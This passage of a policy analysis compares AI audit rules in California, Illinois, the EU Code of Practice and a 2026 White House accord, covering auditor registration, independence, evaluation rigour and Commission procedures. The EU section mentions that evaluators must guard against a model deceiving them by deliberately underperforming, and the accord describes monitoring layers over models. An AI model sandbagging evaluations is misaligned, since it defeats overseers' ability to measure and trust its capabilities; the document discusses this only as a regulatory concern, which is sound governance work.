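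The law doesn't require any company to hire an auditor, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Some supporters of licensed auditors want audited companies to get partial protection from liability. The law offers less than that, so a company has less to gain from finding a lenient auditor.

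An earlier draft, as described by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors to apply. Minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law, and advanced standards would have covered systems that went well beyond it. These levels would have sorted systems by how safe they were rather than audits by how confident readers could be in them. The enacted law has no commission.

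AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, an audit of a purely voluntary safety claim might not need a registered auditor.

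Registered auditors may not have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier drafts would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. These powers resemble part of the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, but the agency would mostly act on suspected violations. Routine inspections would find more violations, because outsiders rarely see audit files and so have little to report.

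### Appendix 3 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Companies must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods and document their own attempts to attack them. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

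Appendix 3 of that chapter requires signatories to carry out their evaluations with scientific rigour, which it divides into three properties:

- **Internal validity** means that a result is true in the test setting and doesn't come from a fault in the method. A company can support it with large enough samples, repeated runs, and checks that the model hasn't trained on the test. In the 5% case, a harness that crashed mainly when the model was making progress would undermine it.
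- **External validity** means that a result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can document how the test differs from real use. The 400 tasks are weak here, because the company's own staff wrote them.
- **Reproducibility** means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can have an independent party repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, the material needed to check it.

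A test can have one of these properties without the others. For example, another team using the same harness and the same 400 tasks might reproduce the 3.9% exactly and repeat the same two faults.

The Code sets no figure for how consistent results have to be. If a rerun gives 19 completions instead of 15, the company and the AI Office could disagree about whether the rerun reproduced the first result. The requirement covers only evaluations, so an auditor's judgement that managers followed a release rule doesn't have to be reproducible, or even traceable.

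The rest of Appendix 3 covers how to run the evaluations. Testers must put at least as much effort into bringing out a model's abilities as likely misusers would, and must give it tools similar to those it will have when deployed. They must reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming. They must also test whether safeguards work as planned and whether people can get around them. The 5% claim would therefore fall within the Code, although the International Network's guidance excludes it.

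Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or they searched early enough and couldn't find anyone qualified. Companies may well use the second exception because specialists are scarce, but they have to justify it in their report to the AI Office.

The company's report must describe its evaluations and include random samples of inputs and outputs, but it doesn't have to include every transcript. The company keeps more detailed records for at least ten years after it puts the model on the market. The public may get only summaries, and the company can leave out sensitive information.

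### When the European Commission evaluates a model

The Commission can evaluate a model if the company's documents don't show whether it complies with the Act, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Act gives the company certain rights along the way:

1. The AI Office may first discuss the company's tests and safeguards with it. The company has no right to insist on this.
2. The Commission requests access to the model, which can include source code. The request must give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fines for refusing.
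3. The AI Office carries out the evaluation or appoints independent experts to do it. They have to keep trade secrets confidential.
4. If the Commission wants to order changes or take the model off the market, it normally has to give the company at least ten working days to respond. It can act first if the matter is urgent. Its decision must state the exact grounds and explain how to challenge it.
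5. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The limit is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These protections are stronger than any Illinois developer has against its auditor, which is reasonable because the Commission can remove a product from a market of about 450 million people. But they mostly concern the Commission's decisions rather than its evaluations. If the experts tested an old build, the company's first guaranteed chance to point this out might come when the Commission was already proposing a penalty. The US government's auditors ask for comments on a draft. The Act leaves the details of evaluations to further rules, which could add a similar step.

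### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 is much shorter, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside assessment, and oversight by an independent committee of the board.

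Each company that signed the accord agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The assessor would check whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The accord doesn't specify what the assessor may see, what records to keep or what to publish.

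Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Desai adds that a firm that helped design a company's controls might then be hired to assess them. The accord has no conflict-of-interest rule against this. A finding would go to the board committee, which has to ensure that the company fixes the problem. This commitment is more explicit than anything in the Illinois law, but if the committee did nothing, outsiders might not know and could not enforce it.

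### Assurance levels, documentation and comparability

None of these texts specifies an assurance level, whether an AAL or the accountant's limited or reasonable assurance. Two Illinois auditors could both write "substantially complied", one after three weeks of reading documents and the other after six months of testing. Each must describe the methods used, so a careful reader could tell the two audits apart, but someone who saw only the company's high-level summary might not be able to.

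The texts don't set a documentation standard for AI auditors either. SB 813 comes closest, since it lists "failure to maintain adequate documentation" among the things California's agency must consider when it writes rules for suspending an auditor. It doesn't define "adequate", and no text has a test like the one for accountants, which requires that an experienced outsider be able to understand the work from the file.

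SB 813 also requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards, where practicable, to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability across regulatory and industry frameworks". This duty applies to the agency and doesn't oblige different auditors to use similar samples or thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly requires machine-readable summaries of companies' risk assessments, which will make the figures easier to collect. But two companies could still both report 3.9% after running completely different tests.

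Different bodies would have to fill these gaps. The Illinois Act gives no agency the job of writing audit standards, so the first auditors and their clients will largely set the practice. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency will publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the law. California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, which is too late to help much with the first round, and Illinois auditors don't have to follow them. In the EU, the AI Office and the European standards bodies can supply the detail.

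Under the White House accord, the companies will meet to set standards and best practices, so the companies being audited would help write the audit criteria. Professional bodies may offer an alternative. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, the main association of American accountants, and a certifier called AIUC. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

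### Bills that could change the rules

Federal law could replace part of the Illinois regime. A developer can comply with the Illinois Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, provided it requires independent audits. The White House accord wouldn't qualify because it is voluntary, though it includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

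Virginia's legislature has asked a joint commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on those in Illinois and California. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, also expects more rules and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If Virginia licenses auditors, a firm that works in all three states could face a licensing system in Virginia, a register in California and neither in Illinois, the only one of the three that requires companies to be audited.
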